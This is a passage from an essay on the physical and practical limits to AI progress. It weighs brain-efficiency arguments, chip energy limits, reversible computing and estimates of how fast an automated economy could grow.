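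He first considered errors caused by heat. A machine stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and heat occasionally knocks the bit over it. For a barrier of energy E, the chance is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At room temperature, a barrier of 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, is about 56 times Landauer's limit and cuts the chance to about 2 × 10^-17.

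Cannell held that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, much as an artificial neural network multiplies an input by a weight. In this analog multiplication, the size of a current represents the answer, so the precision depends on how many charged particles carry the current. A count of N particles fluctuates by about √N, so a synapse needs about 256^2, or 65,000, particles to distinguish 256 levels, which is 8-bit precision. Cannell used 100,000, at about 0.1 eV each. One multiplication therefore takes 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, more than half a million times Landauer's limit. At 10^14 multiplications a second, the brain would need 0.16 watts for this, and he gave a range of 0.1 to 1 watt.

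Cannell then added the energy used by wiring. He treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long and using the energy of a reliable bit, around 10^-19 joules, to pass the signal to the next. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres carrying about 10 bits a second, so by this estimate its wiring needs 1 watt. Since the whole brain uses only 10 to 20 watts, Cannell concluded that it was within about an order of magnitude of the limit for something its size.

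### The rebuttal

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes all three steps. A machine needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit reliably, but when it erases the bit, it can recover all but kT ln 2 of that energy. Arithmetic doesn't have to be analog either. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase only 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.3 eV, compared with thousands of eV for Cannell's synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

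A related objection comes from dividing the number of bits the brain could erase each second among its synapses. With 7 × 10^21 erasures and 2 × 10^14 synapses, each synapse could erase 34 million bits, or about 4 megabytes, every second. The version that circulated gave 600 kilobytes because it rounded the brain's total down to 10^21. By Cannell's own count, a typical synapse handles one signal every two seconds, so it could make 67 million erasures per signal, and it is hard to see what it would use them for.

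Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the whole energy of a bit, as brains do. He thought optical links were too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip, and he doubted that the alternatives would be practical soon. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's critics were right about the physics. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a discussion of his claims, one participant reported working through the erasure problem in detail and finding that Cannell's energy figure for a reliable bit was not a universal limit. The case against his claim about wires was stronger. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) includes a calculation for a 1-watt signal sent through 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. The cable turns 0.906 watts into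 heat, and the signal that comes out could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's lower bound of about 10.

Steven Byrnes, another contestant, explained that the tile model goes wrong because the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time. The wire therefore never holds a row of separate bits that have to be copied from one to the next. The contest's organizer, who had been sympathetic to Cannell and called his own judgment a layman's, decided that the model "seems likely invalid".

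The remaining disagreement is about which devices to count. A coaxial cable is no use inside a chip, and real chips consume 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for engineering reasons. Someone who expects superconducting wires or energy-recovering circuits to remain impractical can still accept a version of Cannell's conclusion, but as a forecast about engineering, not a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics.

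Cannell estimated the energy needed to do what a synapse does. One participant in the prize discussion objected that a machine may need much less to do what a mind does, since a different design might not need anything like 10^14 precise multiplications a second. Neither side's physics addresses this objection.

### Whether an efficient brain would limit AI

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, a data centre can use far more than the brain's 20 watts, which were limited by the food an animal could find. Another participant in the discussion considered an AI as capable as a person that used 1,000 times the power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is below the US minimum wage.

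Cannell largely agreed. He said that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, and that the world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 trillion watts, would support only 250 million such AIs. This limits their number, but 250 million tireless workers of human ability would still be an enormous change, and a larger one if some were as able as the best scientists.

People also differ greatly in what they can do, though their brains use about the same power, so we can't infer from a brain's power use how much better its software could be. Cannell's main target was a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable on the hardware it already has. That scenario requires no gain in energy efficiency. He did argue that the brain's software is efficient too, citing his record of predicting that larger neural networks would succeed, but he called this argument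 "softer and less quantitative". If the brain's energy efficiency slows takeoff at all, it does so by limiting the gains from better conventional chips.

### How efficient chips could become

How large those gains could be is a question about chips, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it without relying on the brain. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Erdil had been among the winners of the contest over Cannell's claims. The energy used by one operation in their model is

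E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V^2)

The first term is for switching transistors and the second is for charging the wires between them. Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of times transistors switch in one operation, with one wire charged each time. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it takes per volt), L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

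Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. For Q they used 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a transistor has to be reliable. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N is at least 30. They allowed up to 3,000 to cover control circuits and other overheads. Wires could be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and voltages could be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. For C they used a range from a tenth of today's value up to today's value, though C had barely changed in 15 years.

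With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each use a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times. The geometric mean of their results was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, which is lower because a high value for either energy dominates the sum. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction.

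They also considered leakage, the current that trickles through a transistor even when it is off. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to become the largest use of power, but a new shape of transistor cut it by orders of magnitude. They found that leakage would be negligible and left it out of the final model.

This limit applies to one technology and is much tighter than the one physics imposes. If a 4-bit operation erased just four bits at Landauer's limit, a machine at room temperature could do almost 9 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 18,000 times as many as this limit allows. The estimate excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that compute inside their memory and anything that recovers its energy.

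The leading AI chip of the time, NVIDIA's H100, performed about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision. To convert their 4-bit limit to 16-bit precision, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy an operation uses grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. That lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. Cannell had put the chips of 2021 one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, so his estimate was only somewhat more pessimistic.

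The comparison for 2026 can use 4-bit precision directly. NVIDIA's specifications for its Rubin chips describe a 100-megawatt site that performs 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. That efficiency is about 340 times below the limit, and each operation still uses about 25 million times the energy of Landauer's limit. These figures count the power of the whole site. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone, which would put its efficiency 240 to 310 times below the limit, rather than 340.

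The gap is wider than the 200-fold gap of 2023, even though chips have improved, because the two comparisons use different precisions. A Rubin chip does about nine times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16 bits, whereas the model uses a factor of 16. At 16-bit precision, the site is about 180 times below the limit.

Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 340-fold improvement would take 23 years. They get the 340-fold figure from their model of the transistor, but the timing is based entirely on the assumption that the trend continues.

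Energy would not stop AI from growing well before then. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues imagined a year-long training run that used as much energy as the world did in 2021. On chips at their energy-efficiency limit, it could perform about 10^35 16-bit operations, or ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training took. Money and the supply of chips would presumably run out much sooner.

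### Computing without erasing

Feynman got past the theorems about electron lenses by questioning their assumptions, and Landauer's limit can be questioned in the same way because it assumes that the computer erases information. Reversible computing avoids erasure. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover them. The saved intermediate results would soon fill the memory, so the machine copies out its answer and then runs the computation in reverse, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing it.

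Riedel cited a 1989 method by Charles Bennett for reversible computing that makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower. Wolpert doubted that this beats Landauer's limit, because a computer that will be used again has to clear its memory and take in new inputs. Riedel replied that only the inputs and final outputs need erasing, and that in most interesting computations they are tiny compared with the intermediate results. Riedel seems to be right, since running the computation backwards clears the intermediate results.

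The hardware is much harder. Reversible logic saves nothing if the circuits waste the energy anyway, and ordinary circuits lose thousands of times kT or more per operation. Engineers can reduce the loss by charging and discharging wires gradually and recovering the energy, but slower charging makes the computer slower. Drexler's slow-moving arms depended on a similar tradeoff, with many slow parts doing the work of a few fast ones.

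Michael Frank, who worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the closest existing examples of reversible computing were rudimentary systems such as simple oscillators. He knew of no fundamental limit on the tradeoff between speed and energy, though he thought there might be one. He expected the transition to reversible computing to take perhaps decades, even after researchers had solved the basic problems. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. In July 2024 he left Sandia for Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to bring reversible chips to market.

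## Upper limits on growth after AI automates research and work

Besides making chips more efficient, developers can advance AI by writing better software and building more chips. If AI and robots took over that work, along with the rest of the economy, a shortage of people would no longer slow growth. Some forecasters have tried to calculate the physical limits of that growth and how fast it could be before reaching them.

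### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the short note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* in 2025. The note measures how much improvements in software, chip technology and chip production could still increase effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles, just as it would with twice the hardware.

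The effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI workers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. A millionfold gain in effective compute therefore doesn't mean a millionfold gain in economic output.

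For chips, Forethought started from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought counted ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, two more than the minimum, and compared the result with the 10^13 operations per joule of chips in 2025:

3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J

3 × 10^19 / 10^13 = 3 × 10^6

That is about 6.5 OOMs, which Forethought counts as 6 in its total. The 10^13 figure is closer to what 2025 chips achieved with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers, but correcting for this would add less than one OOM.

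Ho and colleagues estimate that present chip technology can achieve only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude. No one has a design for the rest. Reversible computing could in principle go past Landauer's limit.

Forethought estimated the limit on chip production from how much energy AI chips could use. The chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these factors would allow 300,000-fold growth, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's light in space would multiply that by another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

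| Source of growth | Room left (OOMs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning, plus judgment |
| Better chips | about 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | Sunlight reaching Earth |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 14 | The sun's total output |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all of the sun's energy. Forethought set aside regulation and other human constraints because physical limits are "easier to analyse", and warned that progress could slow long before reaching those limits.

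None of these figures includes a date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, the 11 OOMs from better chips and more of them on Earth would take about 27 years. The trend could continue that long without reaching physical limits, but that is no reason to expect that it will.

### What the software figure rests on

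Better software accounts for more than half of the 23 OOMs, and no physical law sets that part of the total. Forethought began with Cotra's smallest total, the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, and assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. GPT-4 had taken roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and the next two generations might repeat the jump. Even if the trained GPT-6 got as much out of each computation as a brain does, people would still learn with 100,000 times less computation. This gap gave the first 5 OOMs, which the brain shows to be possible.

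The other 7 OOMs are the middle of a range of 4 to 10, for software that learns more efficiently than a brain. There are good reasons to expect some improvement: people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. But the size of the improvement can't be derived from these reasons. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked people what gains were possible and how big they guessed these would be, then had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very large gains.

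Taken literally, an improvement of 7 orders of magnitude on the brain means training a system with adult human ability using 10^17 FLOP. A single H100 chip could perform that much computation in under two minutes. No known law forbids such training, but nobody has described a program that would achieve it, so the 7 orders of magnitude are not a feasibility claim of the kind Drexler made.

GPT-6 has since arrived, and its training almost certainly took far less than 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the amount, and its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives only the quantity of text, more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Each of these chips can do about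 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so even at full speed, 100,000 of them would need almost 13 years to perform 10^29 operations.

A 100-day run at 40 percent of full speed would use about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 GPUs. The two figures are consistent because the standard chip then was the H100, which is less than half as fast.

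The pattern between generations had already broken with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had found that spending on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, brought larger gains. Anthropic's totals are lower still. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a statement by the company that most of its 2026 models used at most 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, though a reply pointed out that the largest may have used more.

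With 10^27 FLOP in place of 10^29, Forethought's method gives 7 to 13 orders of magnitude of room for software to improve, with a midpoint of 10. With 10^26, it gives 6 to 12, with a midpoint of 9. The supposed limit is unchanged in both cases, but there is less room because the models started closer to it than Forethought expected.

### A solar grid that builds more of itself

Forethought's note estimates how far growth could go. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has studied how fast the economy could grow. He first used US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate growth if AI and robots did all the work with today's production methods. According to Forethought's summary, such an economy could double roughly every year. In June 2026 he asked how much faster it could grow with better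 energy technology.

His calculation depends on the energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy that was spent building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and produces 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into building more panels, it adds a tenth of its own capacity each day. So for a payback time T,

growth rate ≤ 1/T, and doubling time ≥ T ln 2 ≈ 0.69 T

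Solar panels with an energy payback time of ten days can double in number every seven days at best. An economy that runs on them cannot keep growing faster than that, even if everything else in it requires no energy.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and manufacturers build them to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder therefore designed a plastic solar film that machines would roll out across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and its two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, are each half a micrometre thick.

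A square metre of the solar film takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into the other parts. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 km of transmission lines, each watt of capacity takes 0.90 MJ to build, which the system generates in 10.4 days.

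Thermodynamics also sets a minimum energy for making a material from what is found in nature. For aluminium the minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram, and the best plants use at most about twice that. If every material in the design took only its minimum energy to make, the system would recover that energy in about 3 days.

These figures leave out the factories. A smelting cell takes as much energy to build as goes into the aluminium it makes in 16 days. Over decades of use that hardly matters, but in an economy growing at a rate r, the average machine is only 1/r old and has had little time to earn back its cost. Binder added up this effect for 36 production processes and found that it lengthens the payback time to 10.4 + 154r days, with r measured per day. Since r can be no more than one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies

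154r² + 10.4r = 1

The solution is r = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays lengthen the doubling time, because energy used today could have gone into something that was already growing. Binder allowed for the time needed to process materials, the wait until sunrise for new panels, and two to five weeks to build each factory. With these delays, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days.

### How much of this is physics

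The inequality between growth and payback time holds for any energy system, and so do the thermodynamic minimums for materials. The 16-day figure is not a physical limit because it depends on Binder's design. A better design could be faster, and some of the parts might not work as well as he assumes. Nobody yet makes this kind of perovskite cell at scale, and one catalyst in the batteries has to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also relied on Anthropic's model Claude to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build.

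Large errors in those estimates would affect the doubling time less than one might expect. Binder found a doubling time of 32 days with factories as heavy as today's. His formula would also give about a month if every plant in his original design took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai car factory did.

Binder's result applies to a whole economy only if no other sector grows more slowly than energy, and nobody has tested whether that is true. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyze from first principles. In his own input-output model, with present production methods and all energy free, the fastest doubling time is still about five and a half months, ten times longer than 16 days, and the makers of machine tools and steel become the bottleneck. When a reader suggested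 that chipmaking would hold growth back, Binder answered that chips are too small a share of all capital, but said he hadn't investigated it in detail.

Even if every sector kept up, growth at this speed could not last long. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts. Binder's panels would supply 6,000 trillion watts if they covered all the land on Earth, and growth would reach that limit after eight or nine doublings, or between four and five months. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after two or three doublings, though Binder expects engineers could find substitutes or other sources. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in solar energy is about nine times what these panels could collect from all the land, so its figure for energy on Earth looks about one order of magnitude too high unless people also cover the oceans with much better panels.

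Binder left APM, Drexler's molecular manufacturing, out of the main calculation but considered how much it might change the result. Storage and transmission would still slow the growth of an economy built on molecular machines, because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy any battery can hold. If that economy stored power overnight and sent it across a country, it would still take weeks to double. If it could use energy where it collected it, only the thickness of the solar panels would limit its growth, and Binder could not rule out doubling in several days. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Drexler's factories could keep doubling every few hours only with an outside source of power.

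### Epoch AI's proposal

Forecasters have argued at length about how capable AI will become, but *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that they rarely work out how hard the technologies they predict would be to develop. It responds to forecasts such as one by Cotra, who expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two of AI taking over invention. Epoch AI called for more work like Binder's study, the only public example it could think of.

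One proposal is to combine exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. The forecaster first defines a technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. The forecaster then states the assumptions, for example that each AI can do any job a remote worker can and runs on one H100 GPU. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long a given number of these AIs would take to develop the probe, or what resources they would need, and varies the assumptions to see how the answer changes.

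Epoch AI answered the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by proposing a lower bound on what superintelligent AIs could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This reasoning is sound, but it can't set an upper limit, because smarter AIs might succeed even if the expert-level ones would probably fail. In that case, the analysis would at least show which abilities the smarter AIs needed.

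Epoch AI cited Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites as evidence that exploratory engineering can work. Tsiolkovsky made his calculations 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Clarke's proposal was about 19 years ahead of its time. Clarke suggested placing three satellites above the equator, each circling once a day so that it stayed over the same spot. Together they could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He was right about the orbit but imagined the satellites as crewed space stations.

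Epoch AI admitted that it chose these examples to make its point and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failures. We can't calculate a success rate from two successes. We would need a list of proposals chosen without regard to how they turned out, and people tend to forget the ones that came to nothing. Even with such a list, it would be hard to know how to count APM, which nobody has built or refuted.

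The examples also support only part of the proposal. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was possible, and Epoch AI defended its method as a way to find a plausible engineering path, rather than a date. But the method's last step is to estimate how long development would take, which requires knowing how many experiments will fail and how long each will run. Neither example is evidence that anyone can estimate these in advance.

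### Whether institutions set the pace

The main objection to these calculations is that limits so far above current growth are little help in predicting what will happen. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Grilo is right, because the upper limit is compatible with very different growth rates and gives no reason to expect one over another. The world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent a year. If society slowed growth to a hundredth of Binder's maximum rate, the economy would grow at about 17 percent a year, doubling roughly every four and a half years.

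In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the speed of human and organizational change, rather than physics, will set the pace, and that it will matter more than progress in AI's abilities. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

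Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. In their view, the delay depends partly on choices people have yet to make, and it can't be calculated from physical laws.

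They also doubt that AI is close to doing all research by itself. It has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This matters for Binder's and Forethought's estimates, which begin after AI has automated the work.

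Binder argues that economists who predict only a few extra points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. He also found that an automated economy could double about every two years even if people consumed a good part of its output. According to Forethought's summary of the interview, his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, and competition would make it hard for countries to stick to low growth.

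The argument from competition is strongest for factories. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and a country that refused to allow this would fall far behind a rival that did. The argument is weaker for medicine. A country can't gain much by rushing if patients won't take untested drugs, and some effects of a drug take years to appear, no matter how many AIs are studying it.
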